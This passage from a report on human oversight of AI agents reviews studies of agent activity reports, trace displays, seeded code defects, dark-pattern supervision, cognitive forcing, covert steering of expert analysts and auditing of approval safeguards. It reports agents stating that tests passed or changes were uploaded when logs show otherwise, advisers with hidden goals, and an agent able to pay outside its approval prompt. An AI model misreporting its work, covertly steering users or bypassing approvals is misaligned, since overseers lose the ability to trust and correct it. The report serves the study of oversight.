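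*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with the logs of 5,115 real coding sessions. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. This doesn't by itself show that the reports were bad, since a typical session had 59 actions and a report listing them all would be too long. If only a quarter of steps matter for checking, as in the web tasks, a good report could leave out the rest.

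In one report, the agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching through the test files but never running them. In another, it wrote that it had uploaded its changes, but the log contained no upload. The study has no reliable figure for how common such claims are, because the judging model's assessments matched a human reader's poorly.

Also, the further the agent departed from its original plan, the more closely its report resembled that plan. The comparison used only broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so it doesn't show that the reports were false. But if the office agent planned to compare each invoice with earlier payments and then skipped that step, its report might still read as though it had followed the plan. The manager also couldn't treat an incomplete report as a warning, because reports were almost equally incomplete whether or not the developer later had to change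 the agent's code.

Agents' descriptions of finished code changes seem more accurate. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found a poor match between description and code in only 406 of 23,247 proposed changes (1.7%), although the rate for GitHub Copilot was 8.7%. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that descriptions generally fit the code. Both studies used similarity scores, which can miss a single wrong detail. A description can also match an action that was itself a mistake, as the office agent's email confirming two payments does.

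### Three studies of one agent's trace

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better display helps people find an agent's errors. They used Magentic-UI, a system for supervising an agent that browses the web. Its standard display lists the plan, every action and a summary of each group of actions, next to screenshots and a live view of the browser. Each of the three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with agents.

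In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time: putting a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, collecting tuna recipes from a website, and working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. They could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again. Even so, 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result, including 10 of the 12 at the aquarium task.

Some of these errors were in the trace itself. One participant ordered extra items with the pizza, read in the log that the agent had added three things to the cart, and believed it, although the cart contained only two. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none found the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two people realised this, one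 because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching.

The second study tested three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written answer with links to screenshots, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants reviewed finished tasks and judged whether each answer was correct. They caught 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the linked text and 15 of 23 with the list. Each display came with different tasks, so the ranking is only suggestive.

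Participants' explanations are more informative than the ranking. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. But a single wrong step can spoil the result of a sensible process, and a flowchart shows the overall process more clearly than the faulty step. The office agent also followed a sensible process when it opened each document, read the amount and paid the supplier.

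For the third study, the researchers added the list of requirements and assumptions to the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it showed the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the standard trace and four with the redesigned one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper.

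| | Standard trace | Redesigned trace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught the same number of errors with the redesigned trace as with the standard one. Overreliance stayed at 11 of 24 (46%), and accuracy rose slightly only because people rejected two fewer right answers. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe the overall effect on accuracy as not meaningful.

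People who caught an error did so 41 seconds faster on average, but this saving is uncertain because, with 13 cases in each group, the confidence interval includes zero. The rise in confidence among people who missed an error is slightly better supported, since its interval just excludes zero. It is also more troubling, because people who feel sure have little reason to check again.

The green ticks may partly explain the extra confidence. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand but based them on the agent's account, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a tick. This repeated the agent's mistake in a form that looked like an independent check. The study changed several features at once, so it can't confirm that the ticks caused the extra confidence. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have narrowed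 the differences in results. Several said they wouldn't go to that trouble in everyday use.

### Confident about flawed code

*Looks Fine to Me* followed its interviews with a controlled experiment on how such misplaced confidence arises. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it had a visible failure, which the supplied checks caught and explained in a comment. In the other two it had a silent defect, which broke one of the written requirements but passed the checks. The researchers had planted these faults, called seeded errors, to see whether people would catch them. They had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

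Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 they missed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was nearly as high for missed defects as for resolved ones.

The paper separates three things that people often run together when they say someone "checked" an agent's work:

- **Perceived oversight** is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the work. The study measured it with ratings of confidence and thoroughness.
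- **Behavioural oversight** is what they visibly did to evaluate it, such as reading the code, returning to the requirements or running a test of their own.
- **Effective oversight** is whether they found and fixed the planted defect.

Suppose an agent pays a supplier €4,800 too much. A manager who feels sure about the payments has perceived oversight. A manager who also opens the trace and three invoices from it has behavioural oversight as well. Either manager has effective oversight only if they discover the overpayment.

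In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the required checks, but much of what they did could not have exposed the defect. In 23 cases they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code in general terms. In 40 they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could reveal the defect. They recognised what the evidence meant in 30 cases and fixed the defect in 26. Participants resolved the remaining two defects in other ways.

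The choice of check can determine whether a person finds an agent's mistake. In one task, the agent wrote a program to total a customer's charges, but the program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing it with a cancelled charge was sensible but didn't reveal the defect. A test with a charge and an equal refund did, because the balance should have been zero and wasn't.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went on fixing the code, so the difference doesn't prove that slower checking would catch more defects. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful than their ratings of confidence. Among the 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other, 10 rated themselves more thorough on the one they caught. However, the thoroughness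 ratings were informative only relative to a person's own usual level, and couldn't be used to compare how well different people had checked.

Visible failures may have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, with resolution rates from 8% to 75%. The difference remained after adjusting for difficulty, but the evidence is only suggestive. Overall, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure.

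Results improved more clearly between the two halves of the experiment. Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first half and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing the results of their first three solutions. They were no more likely to check in the second half, but their checks led them to recognise the defect more often. Practice could explain this as well as the feedback could. Their confidence barely changed, even though some had just learned that code they felt sure about was wrong.

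Programming skill also mattered. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers resolved 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This suggests that an office manager who knows the accounts would check an agent's payments better than one who knows the agent, but the study tested only programming.

### Watching an agent on manipulative web pages

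Checking afterwards comes too late for some mistakes, which is the main argument for a live view. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how well people supervise an agent on web pages with dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users, such as a box already ticked to share their data or a confusingly worded opt-out.

The researchers built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern. Twenty-two participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's browser agent Operator on the other eight. To supervise it, they watched recordings that showed its written plan in one panel and its actions in another, and they could pause a recording or skip the rest of the task.

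| Dark pattern | Avoided alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful option selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Item slipped into the shopping cart | 70% | 100% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |

The paper's text reports that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its figures show an improvement in 10. In four others, everyone avoided the manipulation with or without supervision, and in two the supervised agent did worse. Only about ten or a dozen people did each task in each condition, so a difference such as 40% versus 25% could be due to one or two people.

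The supervisors also don't deserve all the credit for the improvement. In an earlier test without supervision, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns by itself and paused to consult the user on the other five. The extra item in the shopping cart was one of the 11, so a supervisor could score 100% there by leaving the agent alone. The user's judgement mattered most on the other five, where supervised runs avoided the manipulation 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% for people working alone. Supervision helped, but almost half of those manipulations still succeeded.

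Tang and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to caution. People often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, even when they hadn't noticed the manipulation. Stopping protects the user but leaves the task unfinished.

People also saw less when they supervised the agent. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of tasks when supervising, compared with 59% when working alone. Several had looked only at the product the agent chose, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags and only realised they might be too small when they returned to the site.

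The two panels made this worse. Eight participants described switching between them and often missing actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess the agent's reasons, for instance that it had picked an item because it was the cheapest. Working out what the agent was doing left them less attention for judging the page. A manager watching the office agent could follow every click of the second payment without thinking about the first.

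Researchers disagree about whether to involve people more while the agent works or to help them check the work afterwards. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) favours involvement, and its agent, PISTA, divides a job into steps that the user can inspect and change along the way. In a study with 16 participants, people found errors that, according to the paper, a later review would have missed. Zhang, Hwang and Nam reply in effect that people delegate tedious work to save attention, so a method that demands constant attention defeats the purpose.

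For the office agent, the answer depends on how hard the action is to undo, as it does with approval prompts. According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's summary, *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of oversight strategy affected how many problematic actions people encountered more than how well they corrected them.

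### A display for the second €4,800

A good checking display for the office agent would start with the one comparison that exposes the mistake:

> **7 payments for 6 invoices: please check**
>
> **Northgate Paper:** invoiced €4,800, paid €9,600, overpaid €4,800
>
> **Payments for invoice 2231:** €4,800 at 10:42 and €4,800 at 11:47 (from the bank's records)
>
> **Document used for the second payment:** reminder for invoice 2231 [Open beside the invoice]
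>
> **Sent to the supplier:** one email confirming both payments [Read]
>
> **Not checked:** whether the goods arrived
>
> [Draft a refund request] [Both payments are correct] [Show all steps]

Like the charge and refund in the programming task, the supplier's balance reveals the error even if the manager never suspected a duplicate. As in the approval prompt, the figures should come from the company's records. If the agent supplied them, it would count the reminder as a second invoice and the balance would be zero.

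The document line gives the manager something to verify in place of the agent's explanation. The payment tool can require the agent to attach a document to every transfer, and the display can then open that document at the invoice number, beside the original. The manager sees the word "reminder" without reading the whole trace of the agent's actions, which remains one click away.

The display includes a line about what nobody has checked because a manager could mistake green ticks for general approval. In a week without duplicates, the display should say that the payments match the invoices, without any general mark of approval. A forged invoice that the agent paid once and in full would also leave a balance of zero, so the manager would still need to look at the invoice itself when a supplier is new.

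## Design that discourages overreliance

Even with a good display, the office manager has to decide whether opening an invoice is worth the time. After months of correct payments, leaving it closed may be sensible. As with the approval prompts discussed earlier, a check is worthwhile when the loss it is expected to prevent is worth more than the time it takes.

### When checking stops paying

Suppose a wrong action costs $500, a check finds 40% of errors, and each check takes $3 worth of someone's time. If the agent gets 2% of its actions wrong, a check is worth 0.02 × 0.4 × $500 = $4, a dollar more than it costs. If a better model halves the error rate, the same check is worth only $2. Below an error rate of 1.5%, checking costs more than it saves, so even a careful, unbiased person would stop.

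At a 1% error rate, checking 1,000 actions would cost $3,000 and prevent $2,000 of losses. A person who stops checking is right to do so, even though the ten errors would then cost $5,000.

The sum can mislead because the person who spends time checking often doesn't bear the loss. An employee with a deadline may consider the minutes a check takes but not the $500 loss. People also have to guess the error rate, and someone who has stopped checking won't notice if it changes. If the agent starts a new kind of task and gets 5% of it wrong, a check is worth $10, but the person may still not check.

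Designers can make checking worthwhile again at a 1% error rate by halving the cost of a check to $1.50 or doubling the detection rate to 80%. Either change lowers the break-even error rate to 0.75%.

They can also point people to the risky cases. Suppose a flag marks one action in ten, and those actions contain 60% of the errors. Then 6% of the flagged actions are wrong, and checking one is worth $12, compared with about 89 cents for an unflagged action. Checking only the 100 flagged actions in 1,000 costs $300 and prevents $1,200 of losses.

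### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function interrupts a decision so that the person has to reason about it before settling on an answer. Doctors used these functions, such as checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis, before AI designers did. Most later work on AI advice starts from the experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021).

Their 199 online participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in photographs of meals and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had few. A simulated AI made suggestions and was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence figure. Others used one of three forcing designs: they decided first and could then revise, they clicked a button if they wanted advice, or they waited 30 seconds for it.

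| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Got the whole replacement right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately did far worse than people with no AI. The three forcing designs closed roughly half of that gap. On the stricter measure, which also required the right replacement, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. The three designs didn't differ detectably from each other, so the study gives no reason to prefer having people decide before they see the advice over simply making them wait for it.

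People found the forcing designs more complex, and they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A company that chooses an interface by user satisfaction could therefore pick the one that leads users to accept more of the AI's errors.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that cognitive forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, but this depends on the measure. For the whole replacement, only those who enjoy effortful thinking improved reliably when the AI was wrong (from 2% to 11% correct). For the ingredient alone, both groups improved by similar amounts (21 and 17 points).

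The result has not held everywhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. These were also single decisions on advice, which is quite different from supervising an agent through dozens of steps.

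Deciding before seeing the AI's answer is especially awkward with agents, since a manager who works out each payment beforehand has done the agent's job. The software could instead ask for one fact about the whole batch, which takes a few seconds to answer. For example, before showing the week's payments, it could ask the office manager how many invoices are due. A manager who types "six" and then sees seven payments has a reason to check them.

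Cognitive forcing can also be applied to the agent's plan. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tests it on the plans that an AI presents in writing tasks. It warns that too much disruption can add mental load, harm performance and reduce trust.

### What extra caution costs

Blanket distrust lowers overreliance but raises underreliance, and the meal experiment allows a rough estimate of that price. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, and forcing raised the share of right ingredients there by 19 points. Over all questions, it raised the share by only 1 point. On the questions where the AI was right, the change must therefore have been about

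(1 − 0.25 × 19) / 0.75 = −5 points.

This estimate comes from rounded averages with margins of error, so the true loss could be smaller or larger. Still, people changed their answers much more on bad advice than on good advice, so forcing did more than make them distrust all advice equally. The gain and the loss roughly cancelled out because the AI was wrong so often.

The two effects wouldn't cancel out with a more accurate agent. If an agent were right 99% of the time and forcing had the same effects, correct decisions would fall by almost 5 points (0.01 × 19 − 0.99 × 5). Forcing would then be worthwhile only if a missed error did at least 26 times as much harm as a needless rejection. If a double payment takes an hour to sort out and a needless query takes a minute, forcing is worthwhile for payments. A misnamed file does too little harm to justify it, so the office agent should ask the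 manager to think first about payments but not about files.

### Explanations, confidence figures and sources

An explanation can reduce overreliance by making the AI's answer easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in 2023 in five studies with 731 participants. According to *AI Watchdog*'s summary, explanations reduced overreliance only when verifying the answer took less effort than solving the task unaided.

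For the office agent, "I paid this because it was due" fails that test, because the manager would have to find the invoice and the earlier payments to verify it. An explanation that opens the reminder beside the original invoice passes, because the manager can quickly compare the two numbers. Consistent with this, *AI Watchdog* found that showing part of a solution reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but showing the complete solution worked better. A complete solution lets the reader follow more of the reasoning instead of reconstructing it.

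An explanation can also persuade people who don't check it. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. In the used-car experiment described earlier, fuller explanations came with more acceptance overall, which is consistent with this.

Another approach is to show a confidence figure that flags the risky cases. In the meal experiment, one group saw a line such as "The AI is X% confident in its suggestion" whenever the AI was unsure. The study did not detect any improvement over the group that saw only an explanation.

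Such a figure helps only if it matches the real error rate, so that about nine in ten actions marked "90% confident" are correct. It also misses mistakes the model makes with high confidence, such as the second €4,800. Software can find some risky cases without using the model, for example by checking for a repeated invoice number, new bank details or an unusual amount.

Any flag also gives people a reason to ignore whatever it doesn't mark. In the earlier example, 40% of the errors lay outside the flagged actions, and looking for them at 89 cents a check would not be worthwhile. The flag's designer has to decide whether the company can accept those errors. If it can't, it needs a cheaper check for the unflagged actions, such as an automatic comparison with the supplier's balance.

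Links to sources also make checking easier, but only for people who open them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took citations or a fluent style as a sign of accuracy. Links could therefore make users more likely to accept an answer even if they never open them. Showing the relevant line of the source on the same screen can reduce this risk, because users can read it without clicking.

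### Disclaimers and delays

The most common safeguard is the general disclaimer that an AI can make mistakes and that users should check important information. It doesn't make checking easier or more likely to succeed, and it doesn't refer to any particular action. Mitchell and colleagues complain that companies make users responsible for checking while the means to do it well are "virtually absent".

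A disclaimer can only change what people believe about the error rate, and it changes that belief by the same amount for every action. Suppose the true rate is 1% and a disclaimer convinces the manager that it is 2%. The manager would then check every action, spending $3 each time for an average benefit of $2. If the manager ignores the disclaimer, nothing changes. People can easily get used to a disclaimer because they see the same words under every answer.

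A specific warning, such as "This supplier's bank details changed yesterday," is more useful than a general one because the manager learns which payment is more likely to be wrong and what to check.

Deliberate delay has somewhat better support, since the 30-second wait was one of the forcing designs in the meal experiment. Participants could study the photograph and form their own view while they waited. A delay on an approval prompt gives people the same opportunity only if they have something to examine, such as the invoice. Otherwise they will probably look at another window until the button becomes active.

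A 30-second delay at each prompt would also add 77 minutes of waiting to a coding session, at the rate of about 154 prompts per session calculated earlier. MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, reports that Renee Gosline found benefits from well-placed friction with little loss of efficiency. Placement matters because a 30-second delay before each of the week's six payments would add only three minutes.

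### Practice on planted errors

People can also learn to find errors by seeing more of them. An organisation can plant errors in an agent's output and afterwards show the supervisor which ones they missed. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors canaries and suggest that a supervisor who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining.

Planting errors in an agent's work increases the number that supervisors find. If 1% of the agent's actions are wrong and a supervisor catches 40% of those errors, they find one in every 250 actions they check. Planting errors in another 1% of actions raises that to one in 125. That is still rare, but telling supervisors which planted errors they missed may help more. Such feedback may also be why the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* improved.

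People may learn to find only the kind of fault that is planted. If every planted invoice has a wrong account number, the manager learns to compare account numbers and may still miss a duplicate invoice. Supervisors could also start rejecting anything unusual to avoid missing a planted fault, so the organisation has to count needless rejections. The software must stop the planted payment from going through even if the manager approves it.

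Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance. A manager who expects the results in a performance review will concentrate on passing the test. The same concern applies to the other signals they propose, such as whether someone's review time falls while their approval rate stays the same.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

All of these measures are meant to help people find errors in the agent's work. But much expert work consists of choosing between reasonable options, where an agent can steer the result without making an error. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who use agents still make the decisions that matter.

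Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect. Each worked with Claude Code on data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much an advisory service improved farms' productivity and recommend whether to extend it to all farms or end it.

The task involved five choices, and Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

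| Choice | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Adjust for differences in levels | Compare changes over time |
| Farms to assess | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| Weight of each farm | By production | Equal |
| Recommendation | End the service | Extend it |

For each participant and each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and hidden instructions told the agent which one. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German trade article, the instructions also told it to stay honest, not to alter the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. The participants didn't know about the coin flip, and none guessed.

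On the four analytical choices, the expert participants sided with their agent 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so they were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when their agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. The researchers assigned the agents' sides at random, so the difference can't come from agents and participants independently recognising the better option.

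The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and might be chance (p = .069). But the recommendation depends on an estimate shaped by the four earlier choices. In an unplanned analysis, the agent's sides on those four choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

Participants rarely acknowledged the agent's influence. In justifying their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Asking the experts how much they relied on the agent would have missed most of its influence.

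Experts can make the same mistake about themselves without any AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents judged properties after seeing manipulated list prices. The prices swayed the estate agents as much as they swayed students, but the estate agents largely denied it and credited their own judgement.

KIberblick reports that in 77% of the choices, Claude Code stated its position before the participant had taken one. In 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Herdağdelen and colleagues therefore suggest that agents could ask for the user's view first or give the strongest argument for each option.

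Asking users for their view before the agent gives its own would probably help only in part. When the agent argued against a view participants already had, 60% switched and 40% kept their view. That 40% is well above the 14% of all choices that went against the agent. However, people who state a view early may be surer of it, so making everyone state one might not have the same effect.

The agent probably influenced participants more than it would in ordinary use, because it was instructed to argue for one side. The experiment also used only one task, with artificial data. The participants knew the methods but not farming, and almost a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 people had started.

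But agents have preferences even without such orders. With no side assigned, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. Agreement among analysts who use the same model is therefore weaker evidence that they are right. Two analysts who each follow a shared preference 86% of the time would agree about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²), compared with 50% if each flipped a coin.

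Users can limit how much an agent's expectations affect its work by saying what they want before it starts. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) found that an agent's expectations influenced its analysis of medical data when the request left the method open. With the model GLM-5.2, the influence shrank when the researchers stated which effect they wanted to estimate and which measurements came after the exposure. Users can only specify choices they know about, so Turner suggests standing instructions that make the agent point out each choice the request left open and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently.

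The agent also improved the analyses. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it. If the two groups were comparable, an organisation that removed the agent to protect its analysts' independence would get many more seriously flawed analyses.

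### When neither option is wrong

The measures used so far can't say whether those analysts relied on the agent too much. Both reliance rates depend on sorting the AI's answers into right and wrong, which is impossible if both options are defensible. Herdağdelen and colleagues measured influence instead:

influence = P(choose A | agent favours A) − P(choose A | agent favours B).

This measure is zero if the agent makes no difference and 100 points if it decides everything, but it can't show how much influence is too much. An analyst with no view on whether to weight farms equally may reasonably take the agent's suggestion, just as they might take a colleague's. The 86% includes both people the argument convinced and people who went along without thinking, and the experiment can't separate them.

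*The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people took advice from AI advisers on financial and emotional decisions. Some advisers had a hidden goal of promoting an inferior option, such as a product that locks the buyer into a subscription. These advisers raised the odds that people would prefer an inferior option roughly five- to eightfold, yet between 76% and 87% of participants called them helpful, depending on the adviser and the type of decision. Because the researchers had made one option worse on purpose, the influence was clearly harmful, but asking people whether the advice had helped would not have revealed the harm.

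*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses the person's own values as the standard for judging reliance when there is no right answer. Participants encountered three AI advisers across eight everyday dilemmas. One adviser matched both the decision that the participant's values favoured and the reasons behind it, one matched only the decision, and one matched only the reasons. By this standard, people rely too much when they accept advice that conflicts with their values. The standard is difficult to apply because someone has to establish those values before the agent can influence them.

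An office agent could influence a manager this way when it recommends next year's paper supplier. Suppose one supplier is cheaper, the other delivers faster, and either would be a sensible choice. If the agent always argues for the cheaper one, the manager will probably choose it and remember the decision as their own. Checking for errors would not catch this, but a short note of the company's priorities, written before the agent makes its recommendation, would at least give the manager something to compare it with.

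### Whether agents wear down their supervisors

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse over time because "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's point about fading skills to critical thinking in general, and warn that beginners may never acquire the skills. Experts are also at risk, especially when they work slightly outside their field, such as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language.

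The paper also describes a possible feedback loop, though it doesn't measure it. Developers train and evaluate agents partly on users' approval. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward confident summaries and simplified plans, which make careless approval even easier.

Besides deciding first and planting errors, their proposals include:

- regular work on the underlying task without AI
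- enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and shared shifts for long-running work
- short questions at high-stakes moments, such as what evidence would change the person's mind
- separating the supervisor's role from that of anyone who benefits if the output passes
- removing productivity targets that punish careful checking

These address different problems. A tired supervisor needs a break, and one whose bonus depends on speed needs a different target, but neither has necessarily lost any skill. The fall in catches during long sessions of Anthropic's trial, described earlier, could be due to fatigue or habituation, and either might be gone the next day. Only unaided practice directly addresses skills that fade from disuse. The office manager could process the invoices by hand one week in eight, which would also give the company a set of payments to compare with the agent's.

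Skill affects how people use agents. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) observed 20 professionals doing the same data-science hiring test with the same agent. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the work into parts and examined the output, but they finished less. A company that judged them by the amount completed would have favored the people more likely to produce invalid solutions.

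### Evidence on lasting loss of skill

The most direct evidence comes from medicine, where a study has looked at what people can do without AI after using it routinely. Communications of the ACM and Scientific American both cite this 2025 study of experienced endoscopists in Poland, doctors who examine the inside of the body with a flexible probe, as a sign that routine use of AI can quickly erode skill. But a few weeks of unaided work may have restored the doctors' skill.

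Other findings often cited alongside it concern people while they are using a tool. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professionals reading mammograms, in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. That is a serious harm, but the finding involves only six people and doesn't show that they read worse without the tool. Similarly, Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. One would expect less mental activity during easier work, whether or not the person's writing later suffers.

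A theoretical model by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar shows how advice from AI agents could shrink a community's shared knowledge in the long run, even if everyone behaves sensibly. As the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative explains the model, an agent's tailored advice improves decisions now but weakens people's incentive to learn, and individual learning adds to the knowledge that the whole community draws on. The model doesn't show how large the effect is.

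HRD America's *Skill decay* quotes a researcher, Jarrahi, who says of lost skills, "I don't think you can redevelop it", but the article gives no data for this. Jarrahi argues more convincingly that people who never handled the routine cases will find it hard to judge the difficult ones that the AI passes on to them. Those workers have no old skill to recover, so an occasional refresher won't be enough.

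The main objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. The first reply identifies a real difference but doesn't show that people can't learn to handle it. To settle the question, researchers would have to follow people for months or years, periodically test them without AI, and see whether any lost ability returns with practice.

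Preserving skill would also leave part of the problem unsolved. In the coin-flip experiment, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence, according to 凤凰网. An office manager who still occasionally processes invoices by hand should be better at spotting a duplicate payment, but an agent may steer them just as easily towards the cheaper paper supplier.

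## What code inspection can and cannot establish

Suppose the company with the office agent hires an auditor to check whether its safeguards work. The auditor receives the source code, settings and automated tests, but never meets the manager or the suppliers. This is code inspection, which means judging a system without observing anyone who uses it. It is fast, and the auditor can repeat it whenever the software changes.

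To say that a safeguard works is to make seven claims, and evidence for one doesn't settle the next. For the approval prompt before payments, they are:

| Claim | For the office agent | What can support it |
|---|---|---|
| The measure exists | The payment tool has an approval setting, and it is on | Code and configuration |
| Every relevant path reaches it | No payment can leave by another route | Code, configuration and automated tests |
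| The display matches the action | The prompt shows €4,800 and the bank receives an order for €4,800 | Code and automated tests |
| People notice it | The manager looks at the prompt before clicking | Watching people use it |
| People understand it | The manager realises that invoice 2231 is already paid | Asking people what it means |
| People decide better | The manager refuses more wrong payments without refusing too many right ones | Comparing decisions with and without it |
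| The benefit lasts in ordinary use | The manager still does so after six months | Measuring again later, at work |

An auditor can establish the prompt's existence, reach and accuracy by reading the code and running a test payment, and the result doesn't depend on who will use the program. The other four claims are about people. Two managers can use identical software, and one may catch the second €4,800 payment while the other approves it. The auditor can't determine from the code which manager the company has.

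Reading the code may not settle even a question about software. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of agent programs' source code, warns that whether a permission check comes before the first side effect may depend on how the program behaves when it runs. Code can also disprove some claims about people. For example, if a program draws a warning in white on a white background, an auditor can conclude that nobody notices it. If the warning is clearly visible, though, the auditor still can't infer that people notice it.

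### An audit with three findings

The auditor finds that the approval flag for the payment tool is switched on. The flag alone proves only that someone turned on a setting. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) describes an agent program that accepted rules in its settings against using certain tools but never loaded them. So the auditor traces the flag to the code that reads it, then runs tests. In these tests, a refused payment never reaches the bank, an unanswered prompt counts as a refusal, and changing the amount after approval triggers a new prompt.

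The auditor then lists every account the agent can use and finds a saved login for the company's online banking in its browser. Payments made there never trigger the prompt. "Human oversight of payments is in place" would therefore be wrong, and it would claim too much even without the second route. A better conclusion is:

The payment tool holds each transfer until someone approves it, then sends the bank the amount shown on the screen. The agent can also pay through the bank's website without approval. We did not examine whether managers recognise wrong payments when they see the prompt.

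Next, the auditor finds that the mail tool puts a small image reading "AI" at the top of outgoing email. In test messages, the image disappears when a mail program blocks images, and plain-text messages never include it. The auditor can't tell from the code whether the supplier's bookkeeper looks at the image or what they take it to mean. They might think an AI wrote the email, or that an AI scanned it for viruses.

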